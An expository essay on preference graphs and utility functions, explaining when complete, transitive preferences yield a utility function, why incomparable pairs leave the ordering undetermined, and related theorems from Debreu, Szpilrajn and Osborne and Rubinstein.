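# Complete preferences, preference graphs and utility functions: when the ordering is enough and when magnitudes matter

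## What is a preference graph, and what would it mean for one to define a utility function?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit with its beliefs and desires. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes a group. The theory starts from preferences, which are an agent's judgements that one thing is better than another. A preference graph shows each thing being compared as a point and each preference as an arrow from the worse thing to the better one. A utility function gives each thing a number, with higher numbers for things the agent ranks higher.

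If the arrows in a preference graph never lead back to where they began, we can line the points up from worst to best and number them in order. For some graphs, we can treat these numbers as the agent's utilities, but even then they don't measure how much better one thing is than another. For other graphs, the numbers also imply comparisons that the agent never made. These problems arise wherever someone infers utilities from comparisons, as economists do with consumers and as *Utility Engineering* (2025) does with language models.

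The word "utility" can mislead because its meaning has changed. Economists once largely took it to mean a quantity of pleasure, and held that a person preferred one thing to another because it gave more pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the end of this view to criticisms by Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909. Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should keep to comparisons. Preference then became the basic notion and utility a numerical summary of it, so a utility of 7 no longer meant seven units of anything. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, tentatively credit Ragnar Frisch with the first formal definition of a preference relation, in 1926, and Herman Wold with the first analysis, in 1943, of when a utility function can represent one.

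### Four pizzas

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes an agent with four pizza options: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and both toppings. The agent ranks plain cheese below the other three, and both toppings above either topping alone. It has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom, so if it holds one, it declines to trade for the other. Wentworth suggests picturing a committee of two, each with a veto. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other's topping. Both accept an extra topping, but whichever member would lose their preferred topping vetoes a swap.

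Four arrows are enough to draw this. Two go from plain cheese, one to pepperoni and one to mushroom, and another goes from each of those to the pizza with both toppings. The arrows form a diamond with plain cheese at the bottom and no arrow between pepperoni and mushroom.

The four pizzas are the outcomes, which are the things being compared. An outcome's description must include everything about it that matters to the agent, and the descriptions must not overlap. "Pepperoni" has to mean pepperoni and no mushrooms, since otherwise the pizza with both toppings would count as a pepperoni pizza too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with the example of someone who prefers having a dog to having a cat. That preference leaves open what the person thinks of having both.

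Descriptions of outcomes can also leave out too much. Wentworth imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. If the graph has one point per city, it needs opposite preferences between the same two points, and the traveller looks inconsistent. Including the route in each outcome removes this apparent inconsistency, because "New York, coming from Washington" and "New York, coming from Philadelphia" become separate points.

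### How two outcomes can stand to each other

Osborne and Rubinstein describe preferences as the answers to an imaginary questionnaire. For every pair of alternatives, the individual answers that she prefers the first, prefers the second, or regards the two as equally desirable. She cannot indicate how strong a preference is, so she gives the same answer whether she likes one pizza slightly more than another or far more. She also cannot answer "I cannot compare these", and Osborne and Rubinstein assume that she answers every question.

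We can split a comparison of A and B into two yes-or-no questions: is A at least as good as B, and is B at least as good as A? The answers can combine in four ways, and if both are no, A and B are incomparable.

| Is x at least as good as y? | Is y at least as good as x? | Relation | In the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for x | Arrow from y to x |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for y | Arrow from x to y |
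| Yes | Yes | Indifference | Two-way arrow |
| No | No | Incomparability | No connection |

Pepperoni is strictly preferred to plain cheese because pepperoni is at least as good as cheese, but cheese is not at least as good as pepperoni. Pepperoni and mushroom fall in the last row.

"I have no preference" can describe either of the last two rows. Indifference means judging two outcomes equally good, whereas incomparability means having neither that judgement nor a preference between them. Wentworth distinguishes them by how the agent trades. An indifferent agent will swap pepperoni for mushroom and back again as long as the swaps are free, but the agent in his example keeps whichever it already has.

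Declining a free swap is only weak evidence that an agent finds two options incomparable, because an indifferent agent may also decline if it needs some small incentive to trade. And if an agent picks pepperoni on one occasion and mushroom on another, the choices can be read as evidence that each is at least as good as the other, which is indifference by definition. *Transitivity and Completeness*, a chapter of an online textbook on decision theory, concludes that it is unclear how any behavioural test could detect incomparability without inviting this inference. Indifference and incomparability still differ logically. If pepperoni and mushroom are equally good, anything better than pepperoni must also be better than mushroom. This doesn't follow if they are incomparable, since adding a free drink may improve the pepperoni pizza and still leave it incomparable to the mushroom pizza.

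### Completeness, transitivity and cycles

An agent's preferences are complete when, for every pair of outcomes, it either strictly prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. The four pizzas in the example make six pairs, and the agent can compare every pair except pepperoni and mushroom, so its preferences are incomplete.

Preferences are transitive if, for any outcomes x, y and z, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is also at least as good as z. For the agent, the pizza with both toppings is at least as good as pepperoni, and pepperoni is at least as good as plain cheese. Transitivity therefore requires that the pizza with both toppings be at least as good as plain cheese, and for this agent it is. Transitivity doesn't require the agent to rank pepperoni against mushroom, because no third pizza is ranked between them.

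A cycle is a chain of preferences that returns to its starting point and includes at least one strict preference. The pizza graph has no cycles, but adding an arrow from the pizza with both toppings back to plain cheese would create two, one through pepperoni and one through mushroom. Requiring a strict preference excludes harmless ties. If an agent considers three pizzas equally good, the two-way arrows between them form a loop, but nothing is wrong with the agent's preferences.

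An agent whose preferences form a cycle may pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents to exchange a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with her original stamp and 30 cents less. The example needs some assumptions, chiefly that she would always pay some sum for the next exchange, whatever has happened before. Even so, it explains why so many discussions treat the absence of cycles as the test of whether preferences are coherent.

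### Two ways to read the arrows

A preference graph can be read in two ways. Read literally, it records only the stated preferences. The pizza diamond has no arrow from plain cheese to both toppings, so on this reading it leaves that pair open, along with pepperoni and mushroom. On the other reading, a path of arrows from one option to another also means that the agent prefers the second option. Two arrows lead from cheese through pepperoni to both toppings, so the agent prefers both toppings to cheese, and only the pair of pepperoni and mushroom remains open. Wentworth reads his graph in this second way. If the graph also has two-way arrows, a path made up entirely of them means indifference, and a path with at least one one-way arrow means a strict preference.

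The second reading needs fewer arrows, but it assumes that preferences are transitive. A well-known puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how this assumption can lead to a contradiction. The puzzle has a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with one grain more than the cup before it. A drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so regards them as equally good, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Her graph has a two-way arrow between each pair of neighbours and a one-way arrow from the last cup to the first. This graph describes her preferences correctly when read literally, but it contradicts itself when read by paths, because the two-way arrows make the first and last cups equally good while the one-way arrow makes the first cup better. The arrows form a cycle, and the path reading makes sense only for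 graphs without such cycles.

The path reading is still the natural one for questions about utility, because the ordering of numbers is transitive, so an agent whose preferences are not transitive has no utility function anyway. On this reading, two outcomes are incomparable only if no path connects them in either direction, and a graph is complete if it has no such pair. A graph can therefore be complete with few arrows, and three outcomes in a row need only two.

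### From arrows to numbers

A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome so that, for every pair x and y,

x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y).

Osborne and Rubinstein use this definition, and so does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). The words "exactly when" set two requirements. If the agent judges x to be at least as good as y, x's number must be at least as high as y's, and if x's number is at least as high as y's, the agent must judge x to be at least as good as y.

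Suppose we give plain cheese the number 1, pepperoni 2, mushroom 3 and both toppings 4. These numbers meet the first requirement, because the preferred pizza has the higher number for every preference in the graph. They fail the second, because mushroom has a higher number than pepperoni even though the agent does not regard mushroom as at least as good as pepperoni.

The four numbers do form an order-preserving function. Such a function gives the better outcome a strictly higher number wherever the graph contains a strict preference, and equal numbers wherever it contains indifference, but it may rank the open pairs in any way. Swapping the numbers for pepperoni and mushroom therefore gives another order-preserving function. Wentworth calls such functions "weak" utility functions, and economists call them Richter–Peleg functions. Without the word "strictly" in the definition, a function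 that gave all four pizzas the number 5 would qualify, even though it would contain no information about what the agent prefers.

Some texts define a utility function using "better than" instead of "at least as good as", so that x is better than y exactly when u(x) > u(y). The two versions are equivalent for complete preferences but can differ for incomplete ones. In the pizza example, suppose plain cheese gets 1, pepperoni and mushroom each get 2, and the pizza with both toppings gets 3. These numbers satisfy the "better than" version, because neither pepperoni nor mushroom is better than the other and neither has the higher number. But the agent has not compared those two pizzas, and their equal numbers look the same as those of a real tie. The "at least as good as" version rules this out, and what follows depends on using it.

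Even with complete preferences, the numbers are partly arbitrary. If we leave out the mushroom pizza, then plain cheese, pepperoni and both toppings form a single chain, and we can give them the utilities 1, 2 and 3. The numbers 1, 10 and 11 put the pizzas in the same order, so they are utilities for the same preferences. This relabelling is a monotonic transformation, which means that it always turns a higher number into a higher number. Multiplying by 3 and subtracting 7, an example from Osborne and Rubinstein, turns 1, 2 and 3 into −4, −1 and 2 and is also monotonic. Relabelling 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 1 and 2 is not monotonic, because it erases the preference for pepperoni over plain cheese. A graph fixes a utility function up to monotonic transformation if a utility function exists and any two utility functions for the graph differ only by a monotonic transformation.

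A preference graph without cycles, over finitely many outcomes, fixes a utility function up to monotonic transformation only if it is complete. The pizza graph is incomplete because it leaves one pair of outcomes unranked. Whether that gap harms the agent is a separate question. Wentworth thought in 2019 that it was harmless, but he and David Lorell withdrew that view in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

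Whether the ordering is enough depends on what the agent has to choose between. When each choice leads to a known pizza, a utility function fixed up to monotonic transformation is enough, because the agent only needs to find the available pizza with the highest utility. A gamble, or lottery, is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The standard theory ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The ordering is not enough to rank lotteries this way, because the average depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. An agent with utilities 1, 2 and 3 may choose a different gamble from an agent with utilities 1, 10 and 11, even though both rank the pizzas in the same order.

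## How does a complete graph without cycles produce a utility function?

Suppose the agent with four pizzas decides that pepperoni and mushroom are equally good. Its preference graph now has a two-way arrow between them, so the graph covers every pair. We can set each pizza's utility to the number of pizzas it is at least as good as, including itself. Plain cheese is at least as good as only itself, so it gets 1. Pepperoni is at least as good as plain cheese, mushroom and itself, so it gets 3, and mushroom gets 3 for the same reason. The pizza with both toppings is at least as good as all four, so it gets 4.

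These numbers put the pizzas in the agent's order, and only the two it judges equally good have the same number. The same method gives a utility function for any complete graph without cycles, as long as there are finitely many outcomes.

### Why counting works

The proof relies on transitivity, which complete preferences without cycles always satisfy. Suppose they did not, so that x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, but x is not at least as good as z. Because the preferences are complete, z would be strictly better than x, so the chain from x to y to z and back to x would be a cycle. Conversely, transitive preferences never contain a cycle. If each outcome in a chain is at least as good as the next, transitivity makes the first at least as good as the last, so the last can't be strictly better than the first.

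Let u(x) be the number of outcomes that x is at least as good as. We need to show that x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y).

Suppose first that x is at least as good as y. If y is at least as good as some outcome z, then by transitivity x is at least as good as z. Every outcome counted in u(y) is therefore also counted in u(x), so u(x) ≥ u(y). This half of the proof uses transitivity but not completeness.

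Suppose that x is not at least as good as y. By completeness, y is strictly better than x, so every alternative that counts toward u(x) also counts toward u(y). But y itself counts toward u(y) and not toward u(x), which makes u(y) greater than u(x). So whenever u(x) ≥ u(y), x is at least as good as y.

We needed completeness only to infer "y is better than x" from "x is not at least as good as y". In the original pizza graph, which is not complete, pepperoni and mushroom both get a count of 2 and look like a tie.

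The proof also assumes that each outcome is at least as good as itself. Osborne and Rubinstein's imaginary questionnaire has no question about this, so they assume it separately and include it in their definition of completeness.

Their own proof first shows that a finite set of outcomes always has at least one worst outcome. It then assigns 1 to every outcome tied for worst, removes those outcomes, assigns 2 to the worst of the rest, and so on until none remain. Their example is a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats, where someone wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. The worst seat, at the right-hand end of the front row, gets 1, and the best, at the left-hand end of the back row, gets 2,000. A seat's utility is 50r − c + 1, where r is the row, counting from the screen, and c is the column, counting from the left.

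*Why Subagents?* uses a related method called topological sorting, which orders the outcomes so that every arrow points forward and numbers each one by its position. If a graph is complete and has no ties, only one order is possible, and sorting, counting and removing in stages all give the same numbers.

### Why the graph must be complete and transitive

Preferences must be complete and transitive to have a utility function, whatever method we use to assign the numbers. Suppose an agent's preferences have a utility function u. For any outcomes x and y, either u(x) ≥ u(y) or u(y) ≥ u(x), because we can always compare two numbers. So either x is at least as good as y or y is at least as good as x, and the preferences are complete. They are also transitive, because u(x) ≥ u(y) and u(y) ≥ u(z) together imply u(x) ≥ u(z). This argument works whether the number of outcomes is finite or infinite.

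Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, combines the two results in one theorem. Preferences over a finite set have a utility function if and only if they are complete and transitive.

*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) gives a more direct reason why a cycle rules out a utility function. Each strict improvement around the cycle would raise the agent's utility, but the agent would finish with the utility it started with. The gains would all be positive and yet have to add up to zero, which is impossible.

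These results let us use the counts to test whether any finite set of preferences has a utility function. If it has one, the preferences are complete and transitive, so the counts form a utility function. We can compute the counts and check them against the preferences for each pair of outcomes. A single mismatch shows that no utility function exists. In the original pizza graph, the mismatch is in the pair pepperoni and mushroom. In a cycle of three outcomes where each beats one of the others, every count is 2, but the agent is not indifferent between any two of them.

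### How much the numbers can vary

When there are ties, counting can give different numbers from removing in stages. Osborne and Rubinstein also give an example that has the same pattern as the pizzas, with one best outcome, two tied in the middle and one worst, and uses deliberately uneven numbers.

| Pizza | Count | Stage of removal | Osborne and Rubinstein's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both toppings | 4 | 3 | 5 |
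| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Mushroom | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Plain cheese | 1 | 1 | −17 |

All three columns are utility functions for the same preferences. The gaps in the count column depend partly on the menu. If the menu had ten more pizzas that the agent considered exactly as good as pepperoni, the count for both toppings would rise from 4 to 14, while the count for plain cheese would stay at 1. The agent's attitude to the original four pizzas would stay the same.

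The columns put the outcomes in the same order, as must any two utility functions for the same preferences. If u and v both represent an agent's preferences, we can define a rule that sends u(x) to v(x) for every outcome x. In the table, the rule from counts to stages sends 1 to 1, 3 to 2 and 4 to 3.

We first check that the rule never maps one number to two different numbers, which could happen only if two outcomes had the same value of u but different values of v. If u(x) = u(y), then x and y are each at least as good as the other, so v(x) = v(y).

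The rule is also strictly increasing. If u(x) > u(y), then y is not at least as good as x. Since v represents the same preferences, v(y) ≥ v(x) is false, so v(x) > v(y). The rule is therefore a monotonic transformation.

Osborne and Rubinstein prove the converse in one line. If f is a strictly increasing function and u represents the preferences, then f(u(x)) ≥ f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), which holds exactly when x is at least as good as y. So f(u) is also a utility function for these preferences. Together, the two proofs show that a complete graph without cycles determines its utility function only up to a strictly increasing transformation.

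The rule from u to v covers only the numbers that u takes. In the table, it gives no value for 2, because no pizza has a count of 2. With finitely many outcomes, we can extend the rule to every number by joining the known points with straight lines and adding upward-sloping lines at both ends. With infinitely many outcomes, an increasing extension may not exist.

For example, take someone who always prefers more of a drink, in amounts from 0 to 2 litres. Let v be the amount itself, and let u be the amount if it is under 1 litre and the amount plus 1 otherwise. Both functions represent the preference, but u takes no values from 1 up to, but not including, 2. The rule from u to v leaves every number below 1 unchanged and sends 2 to 1. It can't be extended to 1.5 and remain strictly increasing, because the result would have to be at least 1 to exceed the results for all numbers below 1, but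 less than 1 to be below the result for 2.

The uniqueness proof needs both parts of the definition of a utility function because we moved from numbers to preferences and back. Dean notes that order-preserving functions, which satisfy only one part, need not be unique in this sense.

### Complete preferences with cycles

An agent can answer every question about its preferences and still have no utility function. Osborne and Rubinstein show how this can happen with a simple rule for weighing three criteria. Suppose someone choosing between flats A, B and C prefers whichever flat is better on at least two of rent, size and commute. Her rankings are:

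- rent: A, then B, then C
- size: B, then C, then A
- commute: C, then A, then B

She prefers A to B because of rent and commute, B to C because of rent and size, and C to A because of size and commute. Her preferences are complete, but they form a cycle. This is a version of the Condorcet paradox, better known as a problem for majority voting. If she instead preferred one option to another only when it was better on all three criteria, her preferences would always be transitive but might be incomplete, like those of the pizza committee.

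The same pattern can appear in a record of choices. In Dean's example, a person picks the first option over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. No complete and transitive preferences could produce these choices.

If the arrows point at random, cycles become hard to avoid as the number of outcomes grows. With n outcomes and no ties, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Each pair's arrow can point in either of two directions, so there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possible complete graphs. Each graph without a cycle corresponds to one ranking of the outcomes from worst to best, and there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 rankings.

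| Outcomes | Pairs | Complete graphs without ties | Graphs without a cycle | Share without a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | about 12% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about one in ten million |

These shares show how demanding transitivity is, since with ten outcomes, almost every way of answering all 45 questions would leave the agent without a utility function. They don't measure how often people have cyclic preferences, because people's preferences are not random.

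### Finding cycles by counting wins

When there are no ties, we can check for cycles by counting, for each outcome, how many other outcomes the agent prefers it to. A graph of n outcomes has no cycle exactly when these counts are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1, with each number appearing once.

If there is no cycle, the outcomes form a ranking. The worst wins no comparisons, the next worst wins one, and the best wins n − 1. Conversely, suppose the win counts are 0 up to n − 1. The outcome with n − 1 wins must beat all the others, so we rank it first and set it aside. No other outcome beat it, so the other win counts do not change and run from 0 to n − 2. The outcome with n − 2 wins must beat all the others that remain, so it comes second. Continuing this way gives a ranking in which each outcome beats everything below it, so there are no cycles.

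Mathematicians call a complete graph without ties a tournament, after a competition in which each player plays every other player once, with no draws. *Counting tournament score sequences* lists the possible win counts for three players as 0, 1, 2 and 1, 1, 1. Of the eight possible graphs for three players, six have the counts 0, 1, 2 and are rankings, and the other two are cycles.

In larger tournaments, different graphs can have the same win counts. With five players, there are 12 tournaments that differ in more than the players' names, but only nine lists of win counts. For example, two of the 12 have the counts 1, 1, 2, 3, 3. But if the counts are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, knowing which player has which count is enough to determine every result.

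Any k players have k(k − 1)/2 matches among themselves, and each match has a winner, so together they have at least k(k − 1)/2 wins. By Landau's theorem, a list of n whole numbers is a possible list of win counts if every group of players meets this minimum and the total for all n players is exactly n(n − 1)/2. In a ranking, the bottom k players have exactly the minimum for every k, because they never beat anyone above them.

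The win counts also determine the number of three-way cycles. If three outcomes do not form a cycle, exactly one of them beats the other two. An outcome with s wins beats both members of s(s − 1)/2 pairs, so summing this over all outcomes gives the number of trios without a cycle. With the counts 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, the sum is 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. Five outcomes make ten trios, so the other three are cycles.

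Checking every trio of outcomes is enough to find out whether complete preferences contain a cycle of any length, even if there are ties, because complete preferences with a cycle are not transitive and any failure of transitivity involves three outcomes. Osborne and Rubinstein used this kind of check on an online questionnaire about nine holiday packages, which differed in city, hotel quality, food quality and price. It asked about all 36 pairs and allowed people to call two packages equally desirable. By April 2018 it had about 1,300 responses, and only 15% were fully transitive. The median response violated transitivity in 6 of the 84 possible trios, and the average was 9.5.

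This is far better than chance. Someone who picked one of the three answers at random for every pair would give fully transitive answers about once in 21 billion attempts. But most people who answered every question still gave answers that no utility function could represent.

Some of the violations came from how the questionnaire described the packages. Two of the nine options were the same weekend in Paris with its features listed in a different order. Almost everyone said they were indifferent between these two, but many ranked them differently against a third, similar weekend. A quarter of participants violated transitivity among these three options alone.

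### Infinitely many outcomes

Counting fails when an outcome is at least as good as infinitely many others. If the set of outcomes is countable, we can fix this by giving the outcomes unequal weights. A set is countable if we can list its members as a first, a second, a third and so on, without leaving any out. The whole numbers and the fractions are both countable.

If the outcomes are countable, write them as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. Give x₁ a weight of 1/2, x₂ a weight of 1/4, x₃ a weight of 1/8, and keep halving. Then let

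u(x) = the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over every n for which x is at least as good as xₙ.

The weights add up to 1, so every total is finite. The earlier proof still works, with total weight in place of the count. If x is at least as good as y, every weight in y's total is also in x's. If y is strictly better than x, y's total also includes y's own weight, which is positive and missing from x's total.

An exercise in Osborne and Rubinstein shows why fractions are useful here. Someone prefers any even number to any odd number and, within each group, prefers higher numbers to lower ones. No utility function with whole-number values can represent these preferences. The numbers 3, 5, 7 and so on are all better than 1 and worse than 2, so infinitely many whole numbers would have to fit between u(1) and u(2).

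If we list the numbers in their usual order, the weighted sum gives 1 a utility of 1/2, 3 a utility of 5/8 and 5 a utility of 21/32. The utilities of the odd numbers keep rising towards 2/3 without reaching it. The utility of 2 is 2/3 + 1/4 = 11/12, that of 4 is 47/48, and the utilities of later even numbers approach 1.

### Complete and transitive preferences without a utility function

Some infinite sets are too large to list, and complete, transitive preferences over them may have no utility function. The standard example is a lexicographic preference, which ranks options by one feature and uses a second only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. The person in the cinema has this kind of preference, because the row comes first and the column matters only within a row.

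Now let the outcomes be points in a square, each with two coordinates between 0 and 1. The agent prefers the point with the higher first coordinate and, if the first coordinates are equal, the one with the higher second coordinate. It therefore prefers (0.3, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.9), and (0.2, 0.9) to (0.2, 0.8).

These preferences are complete because any two different points differ in at least one coordinate. They are also transitive. Suppose x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z. Then the first coordinate never increases from x to y to z. If it falls at either step, x has a higher first coordinate than z, so x is better. If it stays the same, the second coordinate decides both comparisons, so it never increases from x to y to z either. In both cases, x is at least as good as z.

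Osborne and Rubinstein prove that no utility function represents these preferences, a result they credit to a footnote in a 1954 paper by the economist Gérard Debreu. Suppose there were such a function u. For each number a between 0 and 1, the agent prefers (a, 1) to (a, 0), so u(a, 1) is greater than u(a, 0), and the numbers between these two utilities form an interval. If a is greater than b, the agent also prefers (a, 0) to (b, 1), so the whole interval for a lies above the whole interval for b. No two of these intervals therefore overlap.

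There is a fraction between any two different numbers, so we can choose a fraction from each interval. This gives a different fraction for every number between 0 and 1. But the fractions are countable, and Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that the numbers between 0 and 1 are not. There are therefore not enough fractions, so the supposed utility function cannot exist.

This problem doesn't arise in the cinema because it has only 40 rows, and the formula 50r − c + 1 sets aside 50 numbers for each. In the square, every vertical line needs its own stretch of numbers, and there are too many lines for each to have one. Since the square is part of the plane, the same lexicographic preference over the whole plane has no utility function either. Two numbers for each outcome, compared in dictionary order, would represent this preference, but a utility function assigns only one.

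### Debreu's conditions

A utility function can exist even when the set of outcomes is uncountable. If someone prefers more money to less and any amount is possible, the amount itself is a utility function. Debreu found that complete and transitive preferences have a utility function if and only if there is a countable set of outcomes Z such that, whenever x is strictly better than y, some z in Z is at least as good as y and no better than x. This condition, called countable order-density, fails in the lexicographic case but holds for amounts of money, where Z can be the amounts that are fractions, because there is a fraction between any two different amounts.

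The condition is enough because we can use Z to construct a utility function. We list the members of Z and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The utility of an outcome x is the total weight of the members of Z that x is at least as good as, plus the total weight of those that x is strictly better than, so some members count twice. Equally good outcomes get equal totals. If x is strictly better than y, x's total includes everything in y's total, and some z in Z lies between them. If z is strictly better than y, its weight counts at least once in x's total but not in y's. If z is as good as y, its weight counts twice in x's total but only once in y's, so x's total is higher in both cases.

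The condition is also necessary. Suppose a utility function u exists. There are countably many intervals with fractions at both ends, and for each one that contains the utility of some outcome, we put one such outcome in Z. If x is strictly better than y and some outcome has a utility strictly between theirs, one of these intervals gives us a suitable z. If no outcome does, there is a gap between u(y) and u(x). These gaps don't overlap and each contains a fraction, so there are only countably many, and we can add an outcome at the upper end of each to Z.

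The lexicographic preference fails this condition because the only outcomes between (a, 0) and (a, 1) have a as their first coordinate. The set Z would need a point on every vertical line, so it could not be countable.

This example also shows that a claim in Aryal is too general. Szpilrajn's extension theorem lets us extend any incomplete ranking to a complete one, and Aryal concludes that any incomplete preference has at least one utility function, in the weaker sense that a preferred outcome always gets a higher number. This is true for countable sets but can fail for uncountable ones, because even a complete ranking may have no utility function. Suppose we add to the square one more outcome that the agent cannot compare with any of the points. The preferences are now incomplete, but they have no utility function even in the weaker sense, because any such function would also represent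 the lexicographic preference within the square.

Order-density can be hard to check directly, and for many economic problems continuity is easier. Preferences are continuous if, whenever x is strictly better than y, every outcome close enough to x is strictly better than y, and x is strictly better than every outcome close enough to y. The lexicographic preference is not continuous. The agent prefers (0.2, 0.9) to (0.2, 0.8), but lowering the first coordinate of the better point even slightly makes it the worse one.

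Debreu showed that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over bundles of finitely many goods always have a utility function, which can be chosen to be continuous. To get a utility function, we can take Z to be the bundles whose quantities are all rational numbers. Suppose bundle x is strictly better than bundle y, and move in a straight line from x to y. Every bundle on the way is either better than y or worse than x. By continuity, we can't pass from the bundles better than y to those worse than x without meeting one that is both, and so ranks strictly between x and y. Every bundle close enough to this one also ranks between x and y, and at least one of those is in Z.

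Making the utility function continuous takes more work, because its numbers can jump even when the preferences do not. In the drink example, u approaches 1 as the amount rises towards 1 litre, then jumps to 2 at 1 litre, leaving a gap that includes 1 but not 2. By Debreu's open gap lemma, we can always relabel utilities, without changing their order, so that each remaining gap has the utility of an actual outcome at both ends. In the drink example, subtracting 1 from every value of 2 or more closes the gap. For continuous preferences, the relabelled function is continuous. Debreu's first proof, in 1954, contained a mistake that he corrected in 1964. *Representations of preference orderings* uses the lemma to prove theorems on continuous utility by Debreu and the mathematician Samuel Eilenberg.

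A continuous utility function reaches a highest value on a closed and bounded set of options. The bundles a shopper can afford form such a set if every price is positive, so some affordable bundle is at least as good as every other. But continuity doesn't make the distances between utilities meaningful, because the cube of a continuous utility function is also continuous and represents the same preferences.

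## What is lost when two outcomes are not compared?

An incomplete graph has no utility function, but if it is finite and has no cycles, it still has order-preserving functions. For the original pizza graph, one such function puts mushroom above pepperoni and another puts mushroom below, so no monotonic transformation turns one function into the other.

For a finite preference graph without cycles, all order-preserving utility functions are monotonic transformations of one another if and only if the graph is complete. If the graph leaves a single pair of outcomes uncompared, it does not determine even the order of the utilities.

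### Why an open pair allows two orders

Suppose first that the graph is complete, and let u be any order-preserving function for it. If u(x) ≥ u(y), then y can't be strictly better than x, because then u(y) would be greater than u(x). Since the graph is complete, x must be at least as good as y. So u is a utility function, and any two utility functions for the same preferences are monotonic transformations of each other.

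Suppose the agent can't compare a and b, and we add an arrow from a to b, which makes b better. If this created a cycle, the cycle would have to use the new arrow, so the old arrows would contain a path from b back to a. That path would make a at least as good as b, which contradicts the assumption that the agent can't compare them. So the new graph has no cycles.

Next, for each outcome in the new graph, we count the outcomes it is at least as good as. Without completeness, these counts may not form a utility function. But by the earlier proof, better outcomes still get higher counts and equally good outcomes get equal counts, so the counts form an order-preserving function for the new graph, and b has a higher count than a.

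The counts are also consistent with the original graph, as long as the new arrow hasn't turned an old strict preference into indifference. That happens only if a path leads from the better outcome back to the worse one, forming a cycle with the old preference. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2026) proves the general result that a graph has no cycles exactly when reading it by paths keeps every strict preference.

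If we add an arrow from b to a instead, the same steps give an order-preserving function in which a has the higher number. A monotonic transformation never reverses the order of two numbers, so neither function is a monotonic transformation of the other.

The new graph may still have open pairs, but we can keep adding arrows in the same way. Each arrow settles at least one pair, so with finitely many outcomes, we eventually reach a completion, a complete and transitive ranking that keeps every preference and indifference in the original graph. With infinitely many outcomes, this process may never finish, but Szpilrajn's extension theorem, published in 1930, guarantees that a completion still exists.

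Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, state the theorem for rankings with ties. They also cite Kotaro Suzumura's 1976 result that preferences, even intransitive ones, have a completion if and only if they contain no cycle. Their definition of a completion requires strict preferences to stay strict. Otherwise, a ranking that tied every outcome would count as a completion of any graph.

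A completion is a ranking that the agent could adopt without giving up any of its preferences. It doesn't necessarily match what the agent would choose if it had to. Nishimura and Ok use one relation for the comparisons an agent finds easy and another for the choices it makes from every pair. They assume the easy comparisons are transitive but allow the choices to form cycles, in which case the choices are not a completion.

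### Counting the completions

In a topological sort of the four pizzas, plain cheese must come first and the pizza with both toppings last, but pepperoni and mushroom can go in either order. These two orders are the completions without ties, and a third completion ranks pepperoni and mushroom equally.

| Completion | Plain cheese | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Both toppings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom better | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
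| Pepperoni better | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Equally good | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Every order-preserving function for the pizza graph is a monotonic transformation of exactly one of these rows.

The number of completions rises quickly as a graph loses arrows. Four outcomes with no arrows have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 completions without ties. Allowing ties raises the total to 75. If tied outcomes share a level, one completion has a single level, 14 have two, 36 have three and 24 have four.

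| Arrows between four outcomes | Completions without ties | All completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 75 |
| One | 12 | 31 |
| Two, joining separate pairs | 6 | 13 |
| The pizza diamond | 2 | 3 |
| A single chain | 1 | 1 |

Sorting finds one completion quickly, even for a large graph, but counting them all is much harder. Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that counting the completions without ties is #P-complete. Nobody has found a fast method for any #P-complete problem, and such a method would also give fast ways to count the solutions to many other problems.

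We can't tell from a single completion which comparisons the agent made, but we can from the full list of completions. Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial Representations of Orderings*, note that a finite graph without indifference and the list of its tie-free completions determine each other. To recover the graph, we draw an arrow from x to y whenever y is above x in every completion. This never adds a preference the agent lacks, because any incomparable pair is ranked one way in some completion and the opposite way in another.

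### Why one number per outcome is not enough

Given two outcomes, either one can be better, or they can be equally good or incomparable. Two numbers are always comparable, so an order-preserving function can't show which pairs of outcomes are incomparable. Andrikopoulos (2020) explains in *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations* that if u(x) ≥ u(y), we can conclude only that y is not strictly better than x. The counting rule, for example, gives pepperoni and mushroom equal numbers whether they are equally good or incomparable.

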